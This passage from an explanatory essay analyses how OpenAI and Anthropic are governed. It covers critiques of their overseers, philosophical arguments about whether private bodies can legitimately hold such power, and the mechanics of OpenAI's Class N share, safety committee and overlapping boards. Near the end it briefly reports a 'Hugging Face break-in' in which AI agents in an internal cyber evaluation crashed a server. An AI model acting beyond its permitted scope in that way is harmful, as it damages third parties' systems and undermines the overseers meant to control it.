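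The evidence for Ben & Jerry's risk is thin. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with guardians of this kind, and Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. The two failures also fit the opposite criticism, that the guardians were too weak. Unilever bypassed Ben & Jerry's directors, and OpenAI's directors gave in after nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians with enough power to start a fight but not to win it should have had less, but one could also conclude that they needed more. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, takes the second view of Ben & Jerry's and attributes the failure to a lack of legal restraints on a parent company whose motives differ from its subsidiary's.

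Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened under directors who answered to people with money at stake, and they are probably right. But such directors would also have been less likely to put the mission ahead of money, which was the reason for having guardians.

### The investors' complaint

Fried and Reiter's question became a practical one for investors in June 2026, when Anthropic filed confidentially to go public (Fortune, 2026). Large investors generally want a company's owners to control it. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other big shareholders, complained that Anthropic's arrangements leave those in charge "accountable to themselves".

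Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, also objected to Anthropic's share structure. He has long criticized companies that give founders more votes than their investment would earn them, because shareholders then cannot replace managers who perform badly. According to Fried and Reiter, each of Anthropic's seven founders appeared to own slightly less than 2% of the company in early 2026, so their combined stake was far smaller than their current share of the vote.

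Anthropic can answer that investors knew the terms and were free to buy something else. This is a fair reply to an investor who complains about a poor return, but it does not help people who never bought shares and are still affected by Anthropic's technology.

### Why each remedy makes the other problem worse

The two groups of critics want opposite changes to the same rules. Not for Private Gain regards other shareholders' power to remove OpenAI Group's directors as a threat to the mission. Fried and Reiter think the same power is too weak to protect investors, since the Foundation can immediately replace any removed director with its own choice. Abolishing the power would make OpenAI's overseers more secure but less accountable to investors, while strengthening it would give directors more reason to avoid decisions that investors dislike.

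Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little. They reply that investors would rarely use one when humanity was truly at risk. Most would not want to dismiss directors who were preventing a disaster, and the rest might fear public anger or government intervention. On this view, the switch would mainly deter unreasonable behavior.

This reply works best when everyone can see the danger. In a more typical case, the overseers would suspect a model was dangerous, the executives would insist it was safe, and a delay would cost billions. Investors would have to decide whom to believe with a great deal of their money at stake, and they could dismiss the overseers in good faith but be wrong about the danger.

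Those who want stronger overseers could instead make them answer to someone other than investors. The April letter called for attorneys general, directors and people with a special interest in the matter all to be able to enforce OpenAI's duty to its mission. Such a rule could protect overseers from investors and still let a court act against those who neglected their duty. The trade-off is therefore avoidable, and arises because Fried and Reiter's remedy gives power to no outsiders except investors.

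Fried and Reiter doubt that attorneys general would hold the overseers to account effectively, since these officials may lack the will, means or political influence to take on OpenAI. If they failed to act, the overseers would be as unaccountable as before. An attorney general with strong political views might also press the overseers to serve a party's interests in the name of the mission, and the April proposal does not rule this out.

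### Whether shareholders can stand in for the public

Fried and Reiter use accountability to investors to mean that investors can replace the guardians. A kill switch would provide the accountability required by the legitimacy objection only if shareholders were a reasonable substitute for the public.

This argument has some merit. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy shares in Anthropic, and pension funds invest on behalf of millions of workers. Investors with holdings across the whole economy also have a financial reason to care about safety, because they would lose heavily if an AI system caused a catastrophe.

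But votes at a company go with shares, which gives rich investors more say and most of the world's people none. Pension managers generally have to look after savers' retirement income, and they do not ask savers how much danger to accept from AI. Even an investor with holdings everywhere would bear only a small part of the harm that a disaster would do to humanity. Anthropic made much the same point in 2023, when it argued that a company's stockholders would not protect outsiders from harm from AI. Even together, Anthropic's outside shareholders cannot outvote its founders on general matters.

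Shareholders could still serve the public by removing lazy or corrupt overseers. But the overseers are there to make decisions that are both profitable and dangerous, and on those the interests of shareholders and the public conflict. Accountability to shareholders is no substitute for accountability to the public. Fried and Reiter do not claim that it is, and they say they do not know whether guardians whom investors cannot dismiss are good for society.

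Their description of guardians as agents without principals is just as troubling for the public. Even if the overseers at OpenAI and Anthropic were independent, well informed, hard to remove and willing to act, as the four conditions for effective oversight require, they would still be private individuals who had chosen one another. The people whose safety depended on their judgment could not replace them.

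## The case that only public authorization can make such power legitimate

Several political philosophers argue that even perfectly faithful overseers would have no right to decisive power. On their view, the right to hold power has to come from the people subject to it, and a good purpose affects only how the power would be used.

These philosophers wrote about private prisons, mercenaries and charitable foundations. Their arguments apply to AI labs only if the labs come to hold power like a government's. Merely selling a chatbot does not give a company such power, though it might hold such power if its systems could determine the outcome of a war.

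Most complaints about privatization concern its results, such as worse treatment of prisoners. *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (Volokh 2026) points out that a government can answer these complaints by choosing a better contractor or writing a better contract. Alexander Volokh, a law professor who thinks results are the right test, reviews two books that seek an objection that, like the legitimacy objection, would stand even if the private body did the job just as well.

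### Rule by private judgment

Governments outsource prisons, welfare offices and even warfare. Cordelli, in *The Privatized State*, argues that a government privatized in this way cannot rule legitimately. Chiara Cordelli is a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, and her argument draws on Immanuel Kant. On Volokh's account, it runs roughly as follows:

1. To be free is to be independent of any particular person's will.
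2. Anyone who settles other people's rights and duties on private judgment subjects them to such a will, even if the judgment is good.
3. People therefore need a shared authority that decides in the name of all, and only representative democracy fits that description.
4. Officials who carry out the decisions use a lot of discretion, so they too must act in the public's name.

The second step rules out even a perfectly faithful trust. Cordelli argues that a people could not legitimately vote for a constitution that installed a benevolent dictator, because its members would then have no part in shaping the rules that bind them. She also rejects choosing rulers by lottery, which treats everyone equally but still leaves citizens passive. Trustees who choose their own successors do worse than either, because outsiders have neither a vote nor an equal chance of being selected.

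In the lecture slides *Privatization, Representation, and Accountability*, Cordelli also explains why faithful conduct is not enough to represent somebody. She imagines a foreign spy who takes a job in the US government and does it impeccably to avoid discovery. The spy does everything an honest official would do but does not act in the public's name, because the job rules out the spy's reason for doing it. An official who works only for the paycheck still counts as a representative, because the job does not rule out that reason.

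Her main example is WorkOpts, a company the state pays to serve 1,200 welfare recipients, including some who are hard to place, and to find jobs for 10% of them. Its managers also owe their shareholders a profit of at least 8%. They hit both targets by concentrating on the people who are easiest to employ, and nobody who is hard to place gets a job. Cordelli thinks the company has failed as a representative even though it fulfilled its contract, because its profit target determined how it interpreted a public task.

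PBC directors are in much the same position as these managers, since they too have to weigh shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. Anthropic's trustees own no stock, which removes the most obvious conflict. But Cordelli treats a private charity's duty to its own ends as the same kind of conflict, so removing the profit motive does not make a private body public. The trustees also have no public mandate to be faithful to.

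Cordelli's argument limits how far Congress could fix this by passing a law that recognized the trust. Volokh reports her claim that a government that outsources a lot loses the staff and skill to supervise its contractors, until it has to outsource the supervision too. Past some point a people has given up its capacity to govern itself, and Cordelli holds that it has no moral power to do so, even by vote. If officials could not understand or overrule a lab's decisions, a statute approving its trustees would not make those decisions the public's own.

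Volokh replies that Cordelli mistakes bad contracts for an inherent flaw in contracting out. A government can insist on a right to intervene in a contractor's decisions or to cancel without penalty, and some company will agree for the right price. This is a good answer for prisons, where a government decides to hire someone and sets the terms. The labs, however, built frontier AI on their own initiative, and Anthropic's founders and lawyers designed its trust without negotiating with a public body. OpenAI did have to negotiate its recapitalization with two attorneys general, but they were not hiring it.

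### Why war is a special case

Cordelli's argument covers any power to change people's rights and duties. In *The Case Against Privatization*, Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel, legal scholars in Israel, make a narrower claim that bears more directly on military power. They argue that private parties cannot carry out certain government decisions. Even if a mercenary does exactly what the state ordered, the act remains the mercenary's own. On their view, the state's use of force in war is justified because the political community is fighting for its public good, and a private party's act cannot be the community's act.

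In Dorfman and Harel's theory, as Volokh explains it, a person is a public official if they meet two conditions, whether or not the government pays them. They must belong to a group of officials who work out together what the public interest requires, and elected politicians must be able to guide and change what that group does. A private employee could in principle meet both conditions, but Dorfman and Harel call this case "fantastic" because the employer would have to set aside its own purposes and defer to the state.

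Anthropic's trustees might at least partly meet the first condition, since they deliberate together about what benefits humanity. They fail the second, because no politician takes part in their deliberations or can redirect them. The trust's designers wanted independence to protect against commercial pressure, but Dorfman and Harel argue that independence from elected government makes an act of force private. They apply this argument to nonprofit organizations too, so nonprofit status doesn't help.

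Volokh notices that Dorfman and Harel confine their argument to wars fought for a state's legitimate interests, such as self-defense. They accept that anyone may fight for ends that don't depend on the state, and their standard example is humanitarian intervention. A defender of the labs could claim the same exception for a lab that used its AI to stop a massacre, or to disable another AI system that threatened everyone. But the exception would cover only the emergency and what it required, so it would not give a company standing control over military power between emergencies.

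Dorfman and Harel (2015), in *Against Privatization as Such*, make a weaker argument about activities that are not inherently public. They contend that privatization cuts the link between decisions and citizens and so erodes citizens' shared responsibility for what happens. Volokh doubts this. He imagines a country where private prisons are so controversial that legislators constantly question their executives, and every failure sets off a debate about revoking the contract. Citizens there might be more engaged than they ever were with public prisons. AI companies attract plenty of such attention, and it can lead to laws, but until it does, even engaged citizens can only complain about decisions that the labs make.

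### Philanthropy that does good

OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust claim to serve people outside the company, much as a philanthropist does, so in that respect writing on philanthropy fits them better than writing on prisons. In *Private Virtues, Public Vices*, Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that large gifts are political acts. She reasons that rich donors' preferences often settle matters that affect the public, and that citizens in a democracy ought to have equal standing in settling such matters. A gift can therefore damage democracy even if it helps everyone who receives it. She also objects to paternalism, in which donors decide what is good for the intended beneficiaries instead of letting them decide for themselves.

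In the Examining Ethics interview *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022), the political theorist says that whether recipients are better off is only one of the questions to ask. If she is right, the OpenAI Foundation could spend its fortune very well on medical research and still leave a handful of directors with too much say over public life. Anthropic's trustees give out no money, but they too interpret the interests of people who have no say in how they do it.

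Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, raises a similar worry about charitable foundations. In *Just Giving* (2018) he observes that companies must please customers and politicians must please voters, but foundations don't have to please either group. A foundation may also last forever, and because it gets tax advantages in the United States, the public helps pay for choices it does not control. Reich still thinks foundations can justify their existence in a democracy by funding long, risky experiments that governments and markets neglect, and whose results the public can later adopt or reject.

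That defense works for a foundation that tries out a new kind of school. It would also work for much of the labs' safety research, which governments are free to copy or ignore. It does not work for military power that no state can resist, because a public that disliked the results could not reject them.

Saunders-Hastings and Reich leave more room for private power than Cordelli does, since both allow that philanthropy can be made compatible with democracy. Their objection also grows with the amount of influence involved, so the labs' defenders could try to answer it by keeping the trustees' power small. But the case for the trustees was that they would control the most consequential decisions.

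### "No one"

Amodei has conceded the factual part of the objection. In November 2025, Anderson Cooper of CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him who had elected him and Sam Altman. Amodei answered that no one had, and said this was one reason he supported regulation. He also said he was uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making such decisions. In September 2026, he told the United Nations that "no leader, no company and no nation can manage this alone", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*.

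To his credit, Amodei did not present the trust as a substitute for an election. His answer implies that Anthropic's structure is at best a stopgap until the public decides. But a person can admit to lacking a mandate and keep exercising the power, and Anthropic's plans to sell shares sharpened this tension. The Straits Times noted that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could concentrate power and wealth in harmful ways, while asking investors to leave control with seven founders.

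The founders' control also drew criticism from outside the investment world. Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik called it "designed to be impregnable" and asked what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety. On the authorization view, though, even if the trustees clearly won such a clash, the power would only move from one private group to another.

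American officials invoked public authorization against Anthropic in the 2026 dispute over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Officials argued that the law and the elected government, not a supplier's terms of service, should determine how the armed forces use a tool.

Dorfman and Harel's theory gives this argument some support, since it requires whoever acts in war to remain open to political direction. But a company that declines to sell is not waging war, and suppliers may ordinarily choose their customers. The refusal looks like a veto only when the government has no other supplier. Anthropic had competitors, so the officials' argument was weaker than it would be against a lab with a decisive lead.

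The officials also assumed that the public has authorized whatever the executive branch wants and no law forbids. Cordelli's conditions are stricter, because even officials can act on private purposes or exceed their mandate. A public that has never debated autonomous weapons has not clearly approved them by electing a president. Even so, voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's founders or trustees.

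### Central banks, judges and juries

Democracies let unelected people hold a good deal of power. Central bankers set interest rates, which can make people lose their jobs and homes, and legislatures deliberately protect the bankers from voters' short-term wishes. A defender of public-benefit trusts may ask why, if that is legitimate, trustees can't legitimately protect AI safety from investors' short-term wishes.

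The comparison is persuasive on independence. Members of the US Federal Reserve's Board of Governors serve terms of up to 14 years, much longer than the one-year terms of Anthropic's trustees. But elected politicians chose to insulate the governors from politics. Congress created the Federal Reserve by statute in 1913, gave it its goals, and can rewrite the statute or abolish the institution. The president nominates the governors, the Senate confirms them, and the chair reports to Congress twice a year.

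The European Central Bank is a harder case. It rests on a treaty that member states can amend only unanimously, so a public act can dissolve it in principle but hardly in practice. Many people complain that it is undemocratic. Still, elected governments signed the treaty and appoint the bank's leaders, whereas a self-selecting board of trustees has neither form of public authorization.

Dorfman and Harel defend independent agencies with a similar argument. They write that an official of such an agency "holds a mandate from the polity", whereas a private agent "holds a right against the polity". The polity, the political community as a whole, can take back the official's discretion when it no longer serves the public, but a private company can insist on its rights even when its choices harm the general interest.

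Volokh thinks the difference is illusory. A government unhappy with a contractor can wait for the contract to expire, or break it and pay damages. If it is unhappy with an independent agency, it has to get a statute through the legislature, which may be harder. Legislatures can also regulate any private business at any time. Volokh adds that juries exercise the state's power to punish although jurors are private people who apply their own views, and that courts make law without following public opinion.

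Private status does not put anyone beyond the law's reach. OpenAI and Anthropic pass the test of whether a public act can dissolve them today, because legislatures could regulate them heavily, break them up or take them over with compensation. They do much worse on the test of whether a public act created them. Delaware issued their corporate papers, but it does so for anyone who files correctly and pays the fee, and it never asked whether these founders should control a technology of this kind. Jurors, by contrast, serve because a court summoned them, and their power ends with the case.

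The labs' pass on the first test is also insecure, because a company powerful enough to prevail over states would obey a hostile law only if it chose to. Governments face a similar problem with their own armies, which could also refuse to obey. They manage it with a public chain of command and a long habit of civilian control, but a trust has no such chain of command. The public's current ability to dissolve the labs is therefore a reason to settle who authorizes them before they become that powerful.

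*Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, a reply to Cordelli, argues that policymaking by unelected officials faces much the same challenge that she raises against private actors. Volokh goes further and doubts that anyone can act in the name of millions of people who disagree. He compares governments to someone who chooses a present with great care for your tastes but is still buying it for you, not in your name. If he is right, the case for public power has to rest less on representation and more on the public's ability to remove those who govern. That does little to legitimize the labs' overseers, because the public cannot remove them.

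### Legitimacy where no democracy is available

Another reply starts from the fact that AI affects the whole world, and there is no world government to authorize anybody. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane addressed a similar problem for bodies such as the World Trade Organization in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They argued that if legitimacy required global democracy, none of these bodies would have it, while the consent of states alone would be too easy a test, because many states do not represent their people.

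Their standard requires that democratic states continue to consent to the institution. The institution must not persist in serious violations of basic human rights, it must provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and its conduct must match its professed goals and procedures. It must also be open enough for outsiders to judge its performance and challenge its goals. An institution can meet this standard and still be far from just.

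A lab could make a respectable attempt to meet most of these conditions. OpenAI's argument that its rivals would be worse is a claim about comparative benefit, and publishing the trust agreement and the safety committee's decisions would help with openness. The obstacle is consent. No world electorate voted for the World Trade Organization, but states created it by treaty and can leave it, so it also rests on public acts that the labs lack.

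A defender might say that this condition is unfair, since American politics has produced no process through which a lab could seek consent. That is a good reason for patience in the short run. But Buchanan and Keohane relaxed the demand for democracy because global democracy was not achievable, whereas any national legislature that wants a licensing law for frontier AI could pass one. A group of democracies could also agree on a common body. The labs could at most claim to be holding the power temporarily, and that claim would be more believable if they said in advance what would end the arrangement. For example, they could promise to give seats on the trust or the Foundation's board to public appointees once a legislature set up a way to choose them.

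### Legitimacy in degrees

Supporters of the authorization view apply it less absolutely than it sounds. According to Volokh, Dorfman and Harel accept that no government represents everyone perfectly and ask only that it be "sufficiently representative". Cordelli allows that a single act of privatization may be harmless while a great many together destroy self-government. In *Debating Privatization*, the philosopher Joseph Heath regards even this kind of theory as too sweeping. He thinks any reasonable person will find some of the privatizations since the 1980s good, some bad and many in between.

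If legitimacy comes in degrees, OpenAI and Anthropic may have more of it than an ordinary company with no outside overseers. The conditions that the attorneys general placed on OpenAI are a public act, but they shaped an existing company rather than creating one. The states can enforce those conditions, though this is a lesser power than being able to dissolve the company. Anthropic created its own trust, so the trust's claim to legitimacy would have to rest on its openness and the quality of its trustees.

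A lab could also move up the scale by having its trust adapt a proposal for public agencies. Cordelli suggests that agencies give board seats to citizens chosen by lot from the people a rule would affect, and let them veto regulations that ignore important interests. In a trust, these seats would count for more if a statute required them, because citizens invited by the company would still hold their seats by its permission.

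Partial legitimacy helps the labs less than they might hope, however, because how much legitimacy a body needs depends on what it does. A hospital board needs very little, while an institution with decisive military power needs about as much as any institution ever has. A lab that was only somewhat more legitimate than xAI would fall far short of that. Partial legitimacy could support limited power, with rules that stop a lab from acquiring decisive power without further public consent.

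### Where the positions part

The labs' defenders, the critics of their overseers and the supporters of public authorization disagree on four points:

1. Who chooses the directors. The labs rely on people outside the ordinary shareholders' control, while Fried and Reiter want investors to be able to dismiss those people. Supporters of public authorization want a public body to have the choice, or at least to set the terms on which others choose.
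2. Who outside the company can enforce the mission. If only insiders and large shareholders can sue, a binding purpose gives the public no remedy. An attorney general who can act, and does, would make the labs partly accountable.
3. Whether control holds when it is costly. The labs' argument predicts that their overseers will give up money or a lead over rivals to prevent serious harm. Many critics predict that they will give way, and some fear that they will resist clumsily and achieve nothing.
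4. Whether purpose can stand in for authorization. Defenders who think it can will look to the evidence on the other points to learn whether the purpose is secure. Cordelli, Dorfman and Harel think it cannot, so for them even the best record would show only that a private ruler had behaved well.

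## How the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI through Class N stock. OpenAI Group, the PBC that runs the business, was formed on 28 October 2025, when Delaware approved its certificate of incorporation. The certificate authorizes 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock and 5.5 billion of preferred stock, according to Logan Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The single common share above 17.87 billion is presumably the Class N share.

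The day before, OpenAI had signed the California memorandum, in which it accepted conditions in return for the state's attorney general not opposing the recapitalization. The California Attorney General (2025) published the full text, which describes the Foundation's powers in detail. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute over the memorandum. Delaware's attorney general secured much the same commitments.

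### What the Class N share allows

Under the California memorandum, only the Foundation's board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The board can also remove them, and Not for Private Gain notes that this takes only a board vote, which is much simpler than a shareholder vote.

OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change the article of its certificate that states the mission;
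- change its corporate governance guidelines;
- sell the company or a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create shares that can vote in director elections, apart from some issues of an existing class called Class B;
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm.

These rights stop OpenAI Group from diluting the Foundation's control or escaping it through a merger, but they do not cover the ordinary running of the business. OpenAI Group's board decides on the budget, the chief executive and most large contracts. If the Foundation disagrees with the board, its main remedy is to replace the directors.

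Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board can also decide to give up control by surrendering the Class N share. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a material loss of Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to study the plan at the Foundation's expense, but the memorandum does not give him a veto.

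### What other shareholders can do

When the recapitalization closed, Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI Group and the Foundation 26%, according to OpenAI. Employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

None of these investors can appoint a director, and they can remove up to a third of the board in a year only by a two-thirds vote. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining stock would have to vote for it. Microsoft could block the removal simply by not voting, because the other investors hold only 47%.

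Even if shareholders succeeded in removing directors, the Foundation would choose the replacements, so shareholders could not install their own board. The threat of removal may still make the other directors more careful of investors' interests.

### Control without ownership

The Foundation's 26% stake consists of ordinary shares, which are separate from the Class N share. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. Aguilar and Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that wanted the charity's assets moved to an independent body. They meant to warn investors that the people choosing the directors might one day have no money in the company.

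A sale could be better for the public because the Foundation's directors would no longer manage an investment that loses value when they delay a product. Their position would be closer to that of Anthropic's trustees. But the Foundation would also lose its votes as a shareholder, so investors would need only two-thirds of the stock held by others to remove a director, instead of the current nine-tenths.

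The Foundation will probably have to sell some of its holdings to fund the $25 billion it has promised for philanthropy. It made only about $41 million in grants in 2025. EconoTimes reports that its holdings at the end of that year consisted of about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares.

These rights presumably come from the Foundation's warrant, which entitles it to extra stock if the share price rises more than tenfold. Not for Private Gain warned that the warrant would reward speed. According to OpenAI, however, the number of extra shares depends on the price when the warrant expires after 15 years, so an early surge that later faded would earn the Foundation nothing. The warrant still gives the Foundation a reason to want OpenAI Group to grow enormously, but much less reason to hurry any particular launch.

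### The mission-only rule

OpenAI Group's directors have the usual balancing duty of a PBC, except on safety and security issues. Under the California memorandum, they may consider only the mission on those issues, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This rule is in the same article of the certificate as the mission, so OpenAI Group cannot change it without the Foundation's approval.

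Suppose a model is ready for sale, but some of OpenAI's researchers think it could help criminals break into hospitals' computers, and another month of testing would cost a billion dollars. The mission-only rule requires directors to ignore that cost, which the ordinary duty would let them weigh against the danger.

The directors could still decide to launch. A director who accepts the OpenAI Charter's case for staying at the cutting edge can argue that a month's delay would put a less careful rival ahead and leave humanity worse off. The argument may be right, but it allows directors to treat commercial considerations as part of the mission, and a court would find it hard to tell whether a director believed the argument or just found it convenient.

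The rule also makes the mission's wording more important. EyesOnOpenAI's *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) accuses OpenAI of dropping explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. The memorandum bases the legal mission on the Foundation's certificate of incorporation as of October 2025, so new wording on a website or tax form would not by itself change the directors' duty. The Delaware Department of Justice described that mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI.

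### What the Safety and Security Committee may order

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board. The chair can attend all meetings of that board and its committees as an observer. The chair also receives the information the company's directors regularly receive, and any other information they get about safety and security.

The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and as a last resort it can halt a release, even when the model meets the company's risk thresholds. OpenAI sets these thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. Not for Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so the framework did not mention the committee's power to go beyond its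 thresholds.

The memorandum also required OpenAI Group and the Foundation to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This is potentially a much broader power than the power to halt releases. OpenAI had to give the contract to California's attorney general but has not published it.

Critics have complained that the committee has no staff. *OpenAI Report Card* treats this as a possible breach of the memorandum, which goes a little too far, because the memorandum does not mention staff for the committee. It does require OpenAI Group to provide, free of charge, the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee lacks staff, the Foundation can fix this, and management has no right to refuse.

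Outside evaluators may also give the committee better information. OpenAI announced agreements with four independent evaluators in November 2026, shortly after California sued it over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The evaluators will be able to see unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each study needs. If their findings reach the committee in time, it could use them to check management's account of a risk.

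A less obvious weakness is that the committee depends on the Foundation's full board. The memorandum requires the Foundation to tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, which implies that the board can make such changes. Directors who found the committee too strict could try to narrow its powers without its consent, although they would have to notify the attorney general and would still owe a duty to the mission.

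### What counts as safety and security

The mission-only rule and the committee's approval right both apply to "safety and security". Aguilar and Bracy say OpenAI Group's certificate does not define that phrase, and the memorandum does not define it either. The memorandum does count everything that committee members do in that role as a safety and security matter. This helps once the committee has taken up a question, but it does not settle which questions management has to bring to it.

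Releasing a powerful new model clearly qualifies. Other cases are harder:

- A training run or internal test may be dangerous before anyone decides to release the model.
- A military contract affects security in the everyday sense, but OpenAI could treat it as a business matter. Not for Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.
- Lobbying against a safety law could affect public safety more than many product decisions do, yet it changes nothing about any model.

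The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal evaluation, so a power to halt releases would not have prevented it. On 27 June 2026, about two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not for Private Gain. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. These look like safety decisions, but if OpenAI classified them as routine engineering, the committee's approval right would not have applied.

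The ambiguity favors management because management usually sees a problem first, and a committee can't insist on approving a decision it has never heard of. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by publishing the relevant clauses of the contract. OpenAI Group must also report publicly every year on its progress toward the mission, which is more than Delaware requires of other PBCs. Not for Private Gain asked it to explain the phrase in its first report.

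### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

In June 2026 the Foundation had eight directors. Seven also sat on OpenAI Group's board, and the eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Safety and Security Committee. In July two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. On 9 September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the Foundation's board. By October, 9 of the Foundation's 11 directors sat on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

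Christiano was appointed seven weeks before the memorandum's one-year deadline for a second director who served only the Foundation. The coalition concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement "but not the intent", and it suspected that the appointment was a public relations move after the Hugging Face break-in. The timing looks convenient, but Christiano knows a great deal about the risks the Foundation is supposed to oversee, and Not for Private Gain had asked for a new director with that kind of expertise.

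OpenAI's structure page had described a slightly different plan, in which a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving exclusively on the Foundation's board. That wording suggests that a shared director would leave the company's board and stay on the Foundation's. Instead, OpenAI recruited Christiano from outside, and no shared director made that move. The number of shared directors fell from eight to seven when the economist Larry Summers left after the recapitalization, then rose to nine with the two appointments of July 2026.

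Suppose the Foundation wants to replace OpenAI Group directors who insist on a risky project. If all 11 Foundation directors vote and a simple majority decides, it needs six votes. Only Kolter and Christiano are not also on the Group board, so at least four of those votes must come from people who are.

Suppose also that OpenAI Group's board consists of the nine shared directors and that each votes the same way on both boards. The outcome then depends on how divided the company's board was to begin with.

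| OpenAI Group's board votes for the project | Votes against it on the Foundation's board, with Kolter and Christiano | Can the Foundation overrule? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 2 of 11 | No |
| 7 to 2 | 4 of 11 | No |
| 6 to 3 | 5 of 11 | No |
| 5 to 4 | 6 of 11 | Yes |

On these assumptions, the Foundation can reverse a decision by the company's board only if it passed by a one-vote margin. Before Christiano joined, the Foundation could not have reversed even that decision, because the four dissenters and Kolter would have had only five of the ten votes. His appointment therefore matters more than the coalition's "two out of 11" suggests, but only when the company's directors are almost evenly split.

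A director who sits on both boards might vote differently on each. On lobbying, for example, the director may balance the mission against profit at OpenAI Group, but has a duty to the Foundation to further its mission. On safety and security the two duties are nearly identical, so a shared director who has approved a launch at the company has no legal reason to oppose it at the Foundation. Sharing directors therefore weakens the Foundation's vote most on safety and security decisions, where the Foundation was supposed to have the most control.

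This makes the Safety and Security Committee important, because it can halt a release without six votes from the full board. But the memorandum bars only the committee's chair from the company's board, so the other members may serve on both.

The memorandum deals with divided loyalty mainly through training. Directors who serve on both boards must attend a yearly session on their duties to each, run by OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The memorandum does not require shared directors to abstain when the Foundation votes on whether to overrule or replace them. Such a rule would give Kolter and Christiano far more influence, but it would also leave two people deciding for a board of 11.

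OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit, because directors who attend the company's meetings know far more about it than outsiders who read quarterly summaries, and two hostile boards could keep OpenAI from acting in an emergency. But Kolter attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, and OpenAI planned the same role for the second Foundation-only director. OpenAI could give the other Foundation directors the same access without giving them votes on both boards.

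Independent directors could use the Class N share to serve the mission. But if most Foundation directors were loyal mainly to the company, Not for Private Gain argues, the share would chiefly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to defend against a hostile takeover by Elon Musk.

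### Directors' business interests

The California memorandum also requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. OpenAI Group's board itself decides who qualifies as independent.

In October 2025, *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* questioned how strictly the board applied the independence requirement. The article cited research by two watchdog groups on three directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose businesses were customers of OpenAI or stood to gain from its growth. Vélez and Vince also run companies that buy from OpenAI, and OpenAI features both companies on its website. Including Altman, an employee, six of the nine shared directors have ties to OpenAI of these kinds. If all these ties counted, OpenAI Group's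 board would fail the requirement.

That standard is probably too strict. Running a bank that uses ChatGPT gives someone little reason to tolerate a dangerous model, and it would be hard to find experienced executives whose companies buy nothing from any AI lab. Owning part of a company that sells to OpenAI is a more serious conflict, because the owner can gain from a deal that is bad for OpenAI.

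*OpenAI Report Card* makes several allegations of this sort, drawing on court filings from Musk's lawsuit and on press reports:

- OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip maker, about two months after the memorandum. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally owned stock in Cerebras.
- OpenAI has been negotiating to buy electricity from Helion, a fusion company in which Altman holds a stake worth about $1.7 billion.
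- Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, is also the chief executive of Sierra, an AI company that OpenAI has named a "Frontier Partner".

The coalition says Altman holds more than $2 billion in total in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, and calls this a pattern of self-dealing. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to look into Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

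OpenAI, however, lists every member of the Foundation's board as of June 2026 except Altman as independent, including Taylor and D'Angelo. The holdings also do not prove wrongdoing. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of computing power and electricity, and it might have chosen the same suppliers even if none of its leaders had owned a share in them. Whether a deal was improper depends on who negotiated it, whether directors without a stake approved it, and whether the price was fair.

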